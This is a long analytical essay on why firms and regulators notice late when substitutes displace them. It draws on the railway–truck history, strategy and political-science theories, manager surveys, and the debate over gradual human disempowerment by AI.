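# Why institutions fail to notice AI threats that arrive through substitution

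## What a substitute is and what counts as noticing it late

Substitution happens when something of a different kind takes over a job that an established product, service or institution used to do. Electric light replaced the kerosene lamp this way, and trucks took freight from trains. Writers on business strategy have studied the process since at least 1960, and many of them hold that managers recognise it late because they watch competitors that resemble their own firm. The same worry now extends beyond business. AI systems do some of the work employers used to give junior staff, answer questions people used to take to encyclopaedias or lawyers, and draft some of the reviews institutions use to check one another. Whether anyone notices such changes in time depends partly on what "noticing" means, and the best-known case in the literature shows how many different things the word can mean.

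### The American railways

In *Marketing Myopia* (1960), Theodore Levitt pointed out that American railways declined even as the need to move people and goods kept growing. Cars, trucks, aeroplanes and even telephones met that need instead. The railways let this happen, he wrote, "because they assumed themselves to be in the railroad business" when their real business was transportation.

In 1936 TIME reported that small consignments (freight that does not fill a wagon) on the biggest American railways had fallen 74%, from 53.2 million tons in 1920 to 14.0 million in 1935, mainly because of trucks.

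Historians are more sceptical of the idea that the railways overlooked trucks. *Delivery to the Customer's Door* (2009), a history of the railways' local collection and delivery services, reports that railways ran these services by truck in the first third of the twentieth century. When independent truckers became a serious threat in the 1920s, railway managers used their strong long-distance business to subsidise local delivery at the truckers' expense. The Pennsylvania Railroad went further, according to Churella's *Saving the Railroad Industry to Death*. Between the wars, it tried to become a general transport company by investing in truck lines, buses and air travel.

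TIME's *Business & Finance* (1933) column described one of these ventures, in which the Pennsylvania Railroad signed up trucking firms in some 2,000 communities to collect small consignments from senders' doors and deliver them to receivers'. Within 260 miles, the range at which trucks competed best, customers paid no more than the old station-to-station rate. The New York Central and sixteen other eastern railways protested to the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal regulator of railways. They knew that truckers had the freight, but they doubted that the service would repay its cost and feared that they would all have to match it. By 1936 the New York Central was planning its own free version. Truckers threatened to strike, and the ICC suspended the plan fifteen hours before it was due to start, TIME reported.

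Beardsley's *Restrictions Against Rail Entry into Other Transportation Fields* quotes a Senate committee that found in 1941 that railways had secretly paid for campaigns to tax and restrict trucks, and had run "spy systems" to catch truckers breaking the law. Beardsley was general counsel of the American Trucking Associations and chose his quotations to suit its case. Even so, the spying shows that the railways had noticed the competition from trucks.

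Donovan, in *Intermodal Transportation in Historical Perspective*, blames the law for much of the railways' loss of traffic. The great railway builders of the nineteenth century ran ships as readily as trains, but Congress and the regulators taught their successors to keep to one kind of transport. The Panama Canal Act of 1912 barred railways from owning any stake in shipping lines that used the canal. In 1936 the ICC refused to let a trucking subsidiary of the Pennsylvania buy an independent haulier, reasoning that railway money could stifle independent trucking. The passage on railways in Levitt's essay mentions none of this. Donovan's account still partly supports Levitt's, since he also blames a lack of vigorous management and thinks that in most cases truckers simply gave better service. Churella rejects both stubborn managers and bureaucratic regulators as explanations. On his account,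 the Pennsylvania's trucking experiments cut costs and raised revenue, and the ICC held them back to save weaker railways that could not afford to copy them.

Mintzberg (2018), in *“Marketing Myopia” Myopia*, objects to Levitt's advice that companies should define their business broadly. Calling a railway a transport company does not give it the skills to run an airline, and a firm that sees a substitute clearly may still be unable to make it.

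For freight, at least, Levitt was right about what happened but mostly wrong about why, since managers saw the trucks early and several tried to use them. His essay is better read as proposing the hypothesis that people who define their work by its form will overlook things that share only its purpose, though the railways are poor evidence for it.

### Alike to producers, alike to users

A substitute is something of a different kind that meets the same need, so that people use less of the original. This definition relies on the idea of function in Michael Porter's *Competitive Advantage* (1985), a standard work on business strategy. Porter's example is again the truck and the train, which look nothing alike but both move freight from one point to another. He advises describing a function by what a product does rather than how it does it.

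Followed too far, that advice makes everything a substitute for everything else. A maker of metal skis competes with fibreglass skis, then with cross-country skis, then with other winter sports, and finally with summer holidays. The clause about people using less of the original prevents this. Summer holidays count as a substitute for skis only if people ski less because of them.

An incumbent is the organisation, profession or public body that now performs a function. Displacement is the movement of that function from the incumbent to a substitute, whether or not the incumbent survives. For example, by 1935 the railways had lost most of their small consignments but were still running trains. An indirect competitor is an organisation that is not yet a direct rival but could take over the incumbent's users or function, such as a haulier that has suitable trucks but does not yet serve a railway's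 routes.

The regulatory perimeter is the legal line around the firms, products or people that a regulator has power over. Congress created the ICC in 1887 to regulate railways, but the commission had no effective power over trucks until the Motor Carrier Act of 1935. Trucks, the substitute, were therefore outside the perimeter for the fifteen years in which small freight was leaving the railways. In Churella's account, the commissioners treated railway trucking as a problem between strong railways and weak ones, which shows how the perimeter can affect a regulator's view of events.

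Much of the difficulty comes from a gap between how things look to the people who make them and how they look to the people who use them. To a railway manager, another railway is the obvious rival, because it has the same track, the same engines and the same regulator. A merchant with a crate of shoes to send sees two ways of getting it there, and cares about price, speed and whether someone will come to the door. Managers live with the producer's view. Porter (2008), in *The Five Competitive Forces That Shape Strategy*, complains that they often define competition as if it came only from today's direct competitors, and gives photographic film as a business whose low returns came from a superior substitute, digital photography. (Whether the film companies saw it coming and held back is a separate matter.)

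Bergen and Peteraf (2002), in *Competitor identification and competitor analysis*, propose a two-stage procedure. A firm first identifies its competitors, including substitutes and indirect or potential rivals, and arranges them in a hierarchy of awareness. It then analyses them by "resource equivalence", which is whether a rival's resources can do the same job as the firm's own, even if they are of another type. By this test, a fleet of trucks on a public road can be equivalent to a locomotive on a private track. The order of the stages explains how a firm can miss a threat, since it never analyses a rival it failed to identify. In a follow-up, *Scanning dynamic competitive landscapes*, Bergen and Peteraf accordingly tell managers to look for products and resources with similar functions. They offer the framework as a tool and a source of hypotheses, and only surveys can establish how narrow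 managers' own lists of competitors are.

### Four ways of not noticing

People say an institution "failed to notice" a substitute when any of four things has happened. Levitt gives an example of each, but the examples rest on his own account, and he admits to putting his case "as boldly as possible".

In the simplest case, nobody in the institution sees the substitute coming. When oil companies depended on selling kerosene for lamps, they competed with one another and with gaslight by making kerosene burn brighter. Then Edison produced a light that needed no oil. Levitt presents this as a surprise to the companies but cites no company papers. Even with them, the claim would be hard to prove, because a memo warning of electric light could have been written and thrown away.

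Sometimes a person inside an institution sees the substitute, but the institution does not adopt it. When pipeline executives at the oil companies could not persuade their employers to go into natural gas, they resigned and founded gas transmission companies that did extremely well.

In other cases, people see the newcomer but judge it harmless. The first real supermarket opened on Long Island in 1930, and by 1933 supermarkets were thriving in California, Ohio and Pennsylvania. As late as 1936, the wholesale grocers' national convention and New Jersey's retail grocers had most of the relevant facts but wrongly announced that there was nothing to fear. They said supermarkets appealed only to bargain hunters, had to draw them from miles around, and owed some of their sales to novelty.

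Finally, people can see the substitute, judge it correctly and do nothing. The oil companies owned the gas and knew that it competed with their heating oil, but they stayed out of the business even after the new transmission companies had plainly succeeded. Such inaction can be stubbornness, or a reasonable decision not to speed up the decline of one's own product. It can also be compulsory, as it more or less was for the Pennsylvania Railroad by 1936.

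The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Watching the outside world more closely helps only where nobody has seen the substitute. It would not have helped the oil companies, whose own pipeline men had told them. The cases also leave different evidence. An ignored warning may survive as a memo or a resignation, a misjudgement as a confident public statement, and deliberate inaction as an accurate forecast with no budget for a response.

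### Recognition lag

Recognition lag measures how late an institution notices a substitute. It is the time between the substitute taking a stated share of a function and the incumbent or regulator acknowledging it on record. If the substitute reaches share s on date t(s) and the acknowledgement comes on date A, the lag is L(s) = A − t(s). An acknowledgement has to name the substitute and accept that it is taking over the function, so the grocers' statement of 1936 would not count.

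In an invented town, a bus company carries people on short trips, and a bicycle-hire scheme opens. A survey each January records the share of short trips that people make on hired bicycles. In its July 2021 annual report, the bus company states for the first time that hired bicycles are taking its passengers.

| Share that starts the clock | Date reached | Recognition lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | January 2015 | 6 years 6 months |
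| 5% | January 2017 | 4 years 6 months |
| 10% | January 2019 | 2 years 6 months |
| 25% | January 2021 | 6 months |

The company's behaviour is the same in every row. If the lag is measured from January 2022, when the bicycles reach 30%, it is minus six months, so the company was early.

The choice of starting share can change which of two institutions looks slower to notice a substitute. In a second invented town, hired bicycles reach 5% in January 2019 and 25% a year later, and the bus company there says so in January 2022. Counting from 5%, the second company took three years and the first took four and a half. Counting from 25%, the second took two years and the first took six months. The difference between an institution's lags at two starting shares is the time the substitute took to grow from one share to the other. A lower starting share therefore adds more to the lag of an institution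 that faces a slower substitute.

Neither 2% nor 25% is the right threshold in itself. Plenty of novelties reach a 2% share and stop, so an institution that waits for more evidence may only be prudent, but one that waits until 25% may have little left to defend. A fair comparison requires choosing the share before looking at the dates, applying it to every incumbent, and reporting the result for more than one share. Measuring lags only for substitutes that won would also bias the comparison by making every delay look foolish. Porter thinks that firms are far more often blindsided by a substitute than too worried about one, but he gives no count of either.

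This report measures lateness by market share because sales volumes can hide a substitute's gains or exaggerate them. When aspartame appeared, some observers expected it to raise saccharin sales for a time by enlarging the whole market for artificial sweeteners. In that case, saccharin would lose share while its sales grew. The tonnage that railways lost between 1920 and 1935 includes losses caused by the Depression, so it does not give the trucks' share, and no one can work out a recognition lag from it alone. It is clear only that the Pennsylvania Railroad had acknowledged the threat by 1933.

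### Substitution by AI

The same terms apply to AI, though displacement looks different for different kinds of incumbent. When an institution such as a publisher or a law firm is displaced, people meet their need with an AI system and come to the institution less. Often they do the job themselves with the system's help, which Porter counts as a form of substitution, so managers see no similar firm winning the customers. When a kind of work is displaced, AI systems carry out tasks that people used to be employed to do. An employer can make this change without dismissing anyone, by not hiring the next person. An oversight body is an organisation or group of staff that checks the work of others, such as auditors, peer reviewers and inspectors. Its own staff can introduce the substitute, as when a reviewer gives a manuscript to a chatbot and signs what comes back. The body loses no clients and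 issues as many reports as before, so to measure its recognition lag, someone would have to find out how much of the checking people still do.

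## Theories of why institutions overlook substitutes

Levitt blamed the railways' decline on managers who defined their business wrongly, a mistake that sharper managers could have corrected. Later theorists argued that even capable people overlook or neglect a substitute because of how their organisation divides up its work, whose money it depends on, or which rules bind it. Most of these theories concern companies, but one comes from political science, and the most recent deals with AI across the economy, culture and the state.

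### Where managers' attention goes

Ocasio's *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (1997) bases a theory of company behaviour on the fact that people can attend to only a few things at once. He starts from three premises. What managers do depends on which issues and possible answers they attend to. What they attend to depends on their situation more than on what sort of people they are. The company creates those situations through its meetings, reports, job descriptions and rewards.

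Ocasio supports the premise about situations with field experiments by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues, who watched whether people dropped litter in parks and car parks. People littered less in clean places than in dirty ones, and least where a single piece of litter lay on clean ground, apparently because it reminded them of the rule against littering. The experiments show that small features of a setting influence what people have in mind, but they are far from showing that a company's committee structure does the same.

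Large companies assign specialists to follow customers, technologies, competitors and markets, and reward them for dealing with matters the company already considers important. A substitute easily falls outside all of their jobs, because the sales department does not list it as a competitor and the engineers do not use it. Somebody may well notice it, but nobody is responsible for reporting it and it is not on any meeting's agenda.

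Ocasio adds that managers share beliefs about how companies in their industry win and lose, and that these beliefs guide which rivals they notice. He argues that Microsoft reacted quickly to Netscape, an early leader in web browsers, because of a belief Bill Gates had already stated. Gates thought Microsoft's hardest task was to be the first company to exploit one shift in computer technology after another, and he saw IBM's misjudgment of the personal computer as a warning.

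The attention-based view of the firm implies that an institution should recognise a substitute sooner if it has a post or regular report dedicated to the function a product serves as well as to the product itself. Joseph and colleagues (2024), in *Research Frontiers on the Attention-Based View of the Firm*, call the theory influential in strategy research. It is awkward to test because Ocasio counts noticing, interpreting, and devoting time and effort all as attention. Unless researchers decide beforehand what evidence will count, such as agendas or budgets, they could mistake a company that saw a substitute and did nothing for one that never saw it.

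### Listening to the best customers

Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School gave the best-known account of companies that see a new technology and pass it over. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), he assumed that companies depend on customers and investors for money, so managers fund the projects their best customers ask for. A new technology often starts out worse on the measure those customers care about and better on something else, such as size or price. It then improves faster than their needs grow, until it is good enough for them too. By then, the newcomers who sold it to less demanding buyers have years of experience with it.

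Seagate, for example, made disk drives for desktop computers. In the mid-1980s its engineers built prototypes of a smaller drive, but the desktop makers wanted more storage and had no use for a smaller box, so managers shelved the project. Other companies sold small drives to makers of portable computers, and within a few years the small drives held enough for desktops as well.

Christensen argued that established companies lead in improvements their customers want, even very difficult ones, but fall behind in simple ones their customers do not want. Later researchers who re-examined his cases found that many fit only part of the pattern. The theory also explains little about public bodies, whose income rarely depends on pleasing customers. It applies more naturally to a large law firm, whose corporate clients bring it complicated disputes. A tenant who asks a chatbot about a deposit was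 never a client, so the firm can listen closely to its clients and learn nothing about the tenant.

### Departments built around the old product

Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, studied companies that looked closely at a new design and misread it. They define an architectural innovation as one that keeps a product's main components but changes how they fit together. A company that makes the old design organizes its departments and lines of communication around it, and its engineers learn which questions usually matter and stop asking the others. These habits act as filters that save time while the design stays the same but mislead people once it changes.

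Henderson and Clark applied the idea in a two-year field study of the makers of photolithographic aligners, the machines that line up a circuit pattern with a silicon wafer so that light can print it. They found that in nearly every case, the established company invested heavily in the next generation of machine but had very little success with it.

Kasper Instruments, one such company, made aligners in which the pattern touched the wafer, and later sold machines that kept a small gap between the two. When customers complained of poor accuracy, the company blamed their wafer processing, which it believed had caused most of the trouble with the older machines. Its engineers also examined a rival aligner from Canon and called it a copy of their own. They judged it by the criteria for the older machines, so they overlooked the real advance, Canon's redesigned mechanism for setting the gap.

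Canon's aligner was the same kind of product as Kasper's, so it wasn't a substitute, but a similar filter could mislead people about a substitute. A newspaper with a department for search engines may make that department responsible for AI assistants, and the department will count the readers that assistants send to the newspaper's site. The count leaves out people who get their answer from the assistant and never click.

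### Rules that stand still

Political scientists call it institutional drift when an institution's effects change because its surroundings have changed but its rules have not. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen described it in *Beyond Continuity* (2005) as one of several ways institutions change slowly. The American minimum wage is a common example. Congress left the federal rate at $7.25 an hour from 2009, and by 2025 inflation had reduced its value by about a third.

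In *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), James Mahoney and Thelen worked out when to expect drift. Their premises are that rules favour some people over others, that no rule covers every case, and that rules need upkeep as conditions change. Drift is likely where opponents can block a new rule and where those who apply the old one have room for interpretation. People who gain from the gap then need only prevent an update. (Mahoney and Thelen also write of "displacement", but they mean the replacement of old rules by new ones, not the movement of a function.)

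Drift should be hard to spot from inside an institution because everyone is still following the rules. The ICC kept regulating railways while freight moved to trucks, which were outside its jurisdiction. If a rule requires a qualified person to sign each report, that person can start signing reports written by a chatbot without breaking the rule, and an inspector who checks for signatures will find them all.

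Each of these theories could be right about different cases, and someone with access to an institution's files could often tell which applies.

| Explanation | Who knows about the substitute | What the files should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Ocasio: attention | Individuals with no duty to report it | Stray remarks, but no agenda item |
| Christensen: best customers | Engineers and managers who have studied it | A sales forecast and a rejected budget request |
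| Henderson and Clark: filters | Staff who examined it and misread it | An evaluation that uses the old product's criteria |
| Mahoney and Thelen: drift | Mostly the people who gain or lose by it | Full compliance, and blocked proposals for new rules |

### The gradual disempowerment argument

In all of these cases the bad news arrives in the end, because customers stop paying, staff resign or voters complain. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask what happens if AI takes the place of the people who deliver the news. They set out their argument as six claims, which come down to four premises:

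1. Economies, states and cultures serve people's interests partly because they cannot run without people's work, thought and cooperation.
2. AI systems will offer cheaper or better alternatives to people in almost every role, and competition will push institutions to adopt them.
3. As people leave these roles, the signals that would reveal the change grow weaker.
4. Changes in the economy, culture and the state drive one another on.

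They conclude that people could lose most of their influence over society, perhaps for good, without any AI system seizing power or anyone choosing that result.

The premise about participation covers two ways people keep institutions useful to them. Some are deliberate, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. Others arise because institutions need people. Shops sell coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas want wages, and customers can buy it because somebody needs their work too. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them educated and employed, and its soldiers can refuse an order. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) adds a constitutional argument that America's founders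 relied on friction from human institutions, in which officials raise objections and judges block orders, and that government by algorithm changes that assumption.

As evidence, Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. But Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so a state can keep serving people for some time after it finds another source of income. The premise allows for this, since it treats dependence as only part of why institutions serve people, but Norway suggests the other reasons can matter a lot.

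Kulveit and colleagues base their premise about replacement on competition. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, whereas a skilled worker takes years to train, so they expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose ground to companies that do not. Earlier machines such as calculators took over narrow tasks, but someone still had to know what to calculate, and AI systems increasingly do that part as well. The effect could also begin before the technology is ready, because people stop training for work they expect AI to do, and employers stop paying for the training.

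Kulveit and colleagues argue that the usual signs of success can improve while people lose influence, and this claim matters most for recognition. They describe an economy that grows quickly while people's share of its decisions shrinks, and a state with less crime and better services in which citizens have less and less say. In their simplified model, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete, so a government that watched wages would be reassured until late in the process. For culture, they draw a comparison with many Indigenous peoples of North America, whose art and knowledge now circulate more widely than before, although those peoples have little influence in the states where they live.

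Some signals would disappear along with the people who used to send them. When oil companies ignored natural gas, their pipeline executives resigned, which others could at least notice. Other signals would continue but mislead. An inflated indicator is a measure of human activity that AI activity pushes up, hiding a fall in the human part, as when a count of new articles includes those that AI wrote. In masked loss of skill, people become less able to do a job unaided, but nobody sees the decline while an AI tool keeps output steady.

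Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, thinks the signals will fail unevenly. He argues that people notice when they cannot find work, but may feel no loss when culture changes, because the change also alters the tastes by which they would judge it. This is hard to test, since a contented public would count as evidence for it. He is probably also too confident about work, because someone who cannot find a job usually cannot tell whether the cause was AI, a weak economy or a better applicant.

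The premise about reinforcement explains why a healthy state may fail to correct an unhealthy economy. Kulveit and colleagues point out that influence can run the other way, as when tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape laws and public attitudes. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people escape poverty but come to depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. Displacement can also be hard to recognize, because the newspapers, universities and regulators that might report it in other institutions can come to rely on AI in the same years.

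The conclusion that humanity could permanently lose control of its future depends on all four premises holding almost everywhere. Institutions can be late to recognize a single displacement if people leave only one function and the signals they used to send disappear with them.

### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that hardly anyone fights back in scenarios of this kind. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse and treat the public as onlookers. But workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s, and American screenwriters struck in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička expects AI to divide societies between people whose livelihoods depend on it and people who have lost work or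 freedom to it. He also expects events to unfold differently in the United States, China and the European Union.

Jedlička's central idea is the "social singularity". Writers on AI use "singularity" for a hypothetical point at which the technology advances so fast that it transforms society. Jedlička argues that expecting a singularity could transform society first, if enough people act on that expectation to change how companies build AI or how governments control it. A warning about gradual disempowerment could therefore help to prevent it.

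Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts, regulation and protest, and give reasons why each would weaken as institutions came to need people less, so the charge that their scenario leaves out resistance is only partly fair. The disagreement is really about whether people will organise while they still have something to withhold. The screenwriters' strike fits both views, since the writers did resist, and they had leverage because the studios still needed their scripts. Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long period before unrest suddenly broke out. He does not specify the conditions under which each of his mechanisms would prevail, so readers cannot tell from his critique how long the quiet period might last.

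His examples also come from trades whose members could see what threatened them. The textile workers knew which machines to break. When an employer stops hiring juniors, there is no such target, and the people who would have got the jobs do not know that they lost out and have no workplace in which to strike.

### Can AI replace officials?

In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi dispute the premise about replacement. They accept that AI could make many administrative processes more efficient and perhaps automate some completely, but they argue that officials constantly choose between aims that nobody can measure on one scale. The Work Projects Administration, an American job-creation agency of the 1930s, had to weigh reviving the economy against giving immediate help to the unemployed.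 No calculation could settle that choice, because someone first had to decide how much of one aim was worth how much of the other. Officials at every level also keep adjusting to one another, which is different from carrying out orders.

This argument does not depend on how capable AI becomes, but it proves less than it seems to. Human officials have no objective scale either. They settle such conflicts by judgement and bargaining, and a government could leave the judgement to an AI system, whether or not that is wise. It could also dismiss people merely because it believes AI will be able to do their work. Shortly after Donald Trump's re-election, Farrell or Shalizi asked someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the federal bureaucracy, whether firing large numbers of experts would harm national security. The person replied that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people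 at most tasks, would arrive in 2026, and that the government would then have to abolish most of the posts anyway. In a companion piece, *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* (2026), Farrell traces such plans to the idea that officials should answer mainly to the people at the top. Anyone who believes this will see the friction that America's founders relied on as a fault to remove.

Farrell and Shalizi also expect AI to lose information that institutions need. Statistical models do better in common situations at the expense of rare ones, and may give no indication when their results are unreliable. An official who meets a case that policymakers did not foresee may rethink the policy, whereas an algorithm may misclassify the case with high confidence. A system that summarises public comments may group the common complaints well but drop the one that reports something new. AI systems are improving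 quickly, so this may become less true. If it remains true, it supports the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that signals will weaken.

Farrell and Shalizi draw a comparison with nineteenth-century Chicago, where traders sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect each load. The owners of the grain elevators bought grain from farmers and blended good grain with poorer grain until the mixture just qualified for a more lucrative grade. Farmers felt that the owners were robbing them, but found it hard to explain how or to organise against a system that looked purely technical. Farrell and Shalizi suspect that citizens will have the same trouble describing what AI is doing to them. They reject the idea of wholesale replacement, but the confusion they predict would delay recognition of a partial one.

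### A closely watched technology

People may now watch AI more closely than any earlier technology, which is a serious reason to doubt that its effects could escape notice. Railway managers in the 1920s had no national polls about trucks. In October 2026, a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64% of US adults say AI is developing too fast. In a Quinnipiac University poll a month earlier, 73% of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

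Widespread worry about AI should help institutions notice these threats in some ways. In Ocasio's theory, managers attend to matters that their organisation regards as legitimate, and few people now have to persuade a board that AI deserves discussion. Worry may also lead voters to press governments to collect data on AI, and reporters to look for cases.

But the two questions are about pace and survival. Someone can answer both with alarm without knowing what share of a newspaper's readers have moved to a chatbot, or how much of an audit people still do. Institutions learn such facts by measuring particular functions. Fear for human survival may even draw attention away from displacement. As Kulveit and colleagues observe, most discussion of AI risk concerns deliberate misuse or a sudden loss of control, whereas displacement is usually a slow change in who does ordinary work.

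Worry can also lead people to see displacement that has not happened. Jedlička remarks that when companies lay off staff, whom the public blames matters more than whether AI was the cause. If people blame AI for every redundancy, accurate reports of displacement become hard to tell from mistaken ones. Close discussion does not guarantee a correct judgement either, as the wholesale grocers of 1936 discussed supermarkets and misjudged them.

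Researchers could test whether general worry about AI helps institutions notice substitution by comparing countries. If it does, recognition lags, measured from the same starting share, should be shorter where more people are worried. If the lags are equally long, institutions probably need something more specific, such as a staff member whose job is to count who still does the work.

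## Surveys and experiments on what managers notice

Researchers can test Levitt's hypothesis by asking managers to list their competitors and explain their choices. If managers define their business by its form, they should list mostly firms that resemble their own, and they should justify the list by describing those firms rather than the customers.

### Who goes on the list

In *Managerial Identification of Competitors* (1999), Clark and Montgomery asked 37 MBA students with work experience and 20 managers on a training course to list the "major competitors" of a current or former employer and to explain each choice. They named 6.46 firms on average. In *Participant Identification of Competitors in a Marketing Simulation Competition* (2002), Faria and Wellington list the ten most common reasons and sort them by whether they describe the rival firm or its customers.

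| Reason for naming a firm | Respondents who gave it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Products offered | 60% | The firm |
| Product positioning | 51% | The firm |
| Geographic scope of market | 46% | Customers |
| Resources | 39% | The firm |
| Customers' perception of the firm | 39% | Customers |
| Price | 33% | The firm |
| Size | 28% | The firm |
| Distribution | 25% | The firm |
| Financial strength | 25% | The firm |
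| Behaviour | 23% | The firm |

Eight of the ten reasons concern the rival, which fits Levitt's hypothesis but supports it only weakly. Clark and Montgomery left "major competitor" undefined, and many people take the phrase to mean a firm in the same trade. The answers also do not show whether anyone left out a firm that was taking their customers.

Faria and Wellington got similar reasons from 96 student-run companies in two business games, where about 70% of teams chose their main competitor by its earnings. But they admit that the games gave teams plenty of data on rival companies and little on buyers. Each game also had a fixed set of five or six similar companies, so no substitute could enter.

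Other surveys produce lists just as short. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Competitive Cognition*, top managers at commercial banks in three cities counted 5.23 banks with a strategy like their own, and grocers in a small American town counted 3.93 major competitors. Scottish knitwear makers picked an average of seven rivals from a list of 261. (The same article gives a lower figure for Clark and Montgomery's respondents, who in its account regarded only 3.07 of their 6.46 competitors as major.)

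Managers have limited attention and cannot follow 261 knitwear makers, so a short list is not a mistake in itself. It matters whether they choose the firms on it by resemblance to their own or by where their customers might go instead.

### Where shopkeepers draw the line

Porac and Thomas (1988), in *Taxonomic Cognitive Structures in Managerial Competitive Sensemaking*, studied which businesses retail managers saw as competitors in an American city of about 94,000 people. They first asked local managers what kinds of retailer the city had and reduced the answers to 52 kinds. Then 25 managers, each from a different kind of shop, rated all 52 as competitors of their own business, from 1 ("not a competitor at all") to 7 ("very strong competitor").

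Managers gave their own kind of shop an average of 6.96 and the other 51 kinds an average of 1.18, with almost nothing in between. Yet managers in the same group mentioned magazines when they described what drug stores sell, so they knew that different kinds of shop could sell the same thing.

Porac and Thomas next interviewed the managers of 29 of the city's 31 supermarkets and convenience stores. Nearly all (96%) regarded either every supermarket or every convenience store as a major competitor. Fewer than half said the same of all grocery shops, and none said it of all retailers.

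Porac and Thomas used the term "secondary competitors" for businesses that might affect a manager's own but that the manager spent little time thinking about. Only 28% of the grocers' answers about secondary competitors named businesses in the part of the grocery trade under study, compared with 76% of their answers about major competitors. The grocers could name other kinds of business that might take their sales, but they gave them little thought.

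The ratings could still be correct. A florist takes few customers from a butcher, and nobody measured whether shoppers were moving from one kind of shop to another. Porac and Thomas also warn that they studied a stable trade that its managers understood well. They speculate that when conditions change, managers with settled ideas of who competes with whom will play down new kinds of rival or miss them. But one of their two examples is Levitt's railways, whose managers knew about the trucks.

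### Do producers and customers see the same market?

Managers in one trade may also get their view of the market from one another. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, Porac and colleagues' 1995 study of Scottish knitwear makers argues that firms create a market's boundaries by watching each other until they share a view of what a typical competitor looks like. If so, the whole trade could overlook the same newcomer, and a manager who asked people at other firms would find that they weren't worried either.

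Ng, Westgren and Sonka (2009), in *Competitive blind spots in an institutional field*, argue that firms in an industry do not all share the same picture of competition. They surveyed firms along the supply chain for pig genetics, from the suppliers of breeding lines to their customers. The firms disagreed about which features of a supplier mattered and which suppliers belonged in the same group. Ng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, which they say leads managers to form a self-centred view of competition without realising that their customers see it differently.

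The two findings are compatible, because the knitwear makers were all producers while the pig survey included buyers. Producers may agree with each other but disagree with their buyers. If so, it would be worthwhile for a firm to ask its customers what they would use if it closed, as well as what they think of its product. However, the disagreement does not prove that the customers were right.

### Rivals of rivals

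Surveys record what managers believe at one moment. To find out where new competitors come from, Downing, Kang and Markman (*What You Don't See Can Hurt You*, 2019) studied companies in customer experience management, a business that includes software for collecting and analysing customers' opinions. They followed 25 firms and the companies around them, 2,920 in all, from 2007 to 2016. Their data came from CrunchBase, a database that draws on technology news to record which firms compete.

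The sample had about 15.8 million observations, each covering one pair of firms in one year. The two firms competed in 142,446 of them, or fewer than one in a hundred.

Downing and colleagues treat the industry as a network in which a line joins any two competitors. The degree of separation between two firms is the smallest number of lines that connects them. A direct rival is one degree away, a rival's rival is two degrees away, and a rival of that firm is three degrees away. If each firm added three new rivals to the network, a company would have 3 firms at one degree, 9 at two, 27 at three and 81 at four.

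They then estimated what makes an encounter more likely, using a statistical model that accounts for how rivalries in a network affect one another. The effect sizes below come from the 532-firm network around Qualtrics, a survey-software maker. Each row compares two possible encounters that are otherwise alike.

| Difference between the two encounters | Change in probability |
|---|---|
| The firms are highly diversified instead of barely diversified | +172% |
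| One firm is under much more competitive pressure than the other, instead of about the same | +80% |
| The encounter would make a rival's rival into a direct rival, closing a triangle | +84% |
| The encounter would bring in a firm from three degrees away, closing a ring of four | +24% |
| The encounter would bring in a firm from four degrees away, closing a ring of five | −2% |

"Highly" and "barely" diversified mean the 84th and 16th percentiles, and the pressure comparison uses the same cut-offs. The percentages are relative increases from a very small starting chance, so even after a 172% rise, most pairs of firms are still unaware of each other.

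Downing and colleagues conclude that third-degree rivals are the most likely to catch a firm by surprise. Each one is less likely to become a direct rival than a second-degree rival (a rival's rival), but second-degree rivals are easy to find because they already compete with a company the firm watches. A firm and its third-degree rival have no competitor in common, so managers who track only whom their competitors compete with will miss the third-degree rival. New rivalries with firms four or more degrees away are too rare to justify the effort of watching for them.

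To check that Qualtrics was not a special case, Downing and colleagues repeated the analysis for 24 other firms. Diversification, triangles and distance had the expected effects in all 25 networks, and unequal pressure did in 24 of the 25. These tests are not fully independent, because the researchers chose the other firms from among Qualtrics's rivals and likely rivals. All 25 networks belong to one fast-moving industry, so the pattern may differ in freight or publishing.

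The study's larger limit is that it predicts encounters and does not measure what managers saw. The Pennsylvania Railroad's contest with truckers would count as an encounter however long its managers had expected it. Downing and colleagues infer from the network, not from managers' reports, that third-degree rivals are unexpected. The data also leave out substitution that involves no rival firm, as when customers start doing a job themselves.

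Thatchenkery and Katila (2021), in *Seeing What Others Miss*, criticise this and similar studies for leaving out perceptions. They recorded which firms each of 121 American software companies regarded as competitors between 1995 and 2012, and compared this with the companies' 8,502 product launches. Companies that watched firms on the fringe of the industry, which few others regarded as competitors, launched more new products. So did companies whose chosen competitors took no notice of one another. Companies that kept changing which firms they watched launched fewer.

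Inventive companies might be more curious about unusual competitors. Thatchenkery and Katila tried to rule out this explanation by using the American government's antitrust case against Microsoft, which affected whom companies watched for reasons unrelated to their own inventiveness. But a company that launches more products does not necessarily recognise a substitute sooner.

Their interviews include a case much closer to late recognition. A board member said his firm had lost a large contract to a company it had dismissed because that company's product had fewer features. The customer offered to go through the two products side by side, and it turned out that the customer's finance staff could start using the rival's product with very little training. Like the engineers at Kasper who called Canon's aligner a copy, the firm had judged a competitor by its own criteria and missed what the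 buyer valued.

### What managers know about the rivals they name

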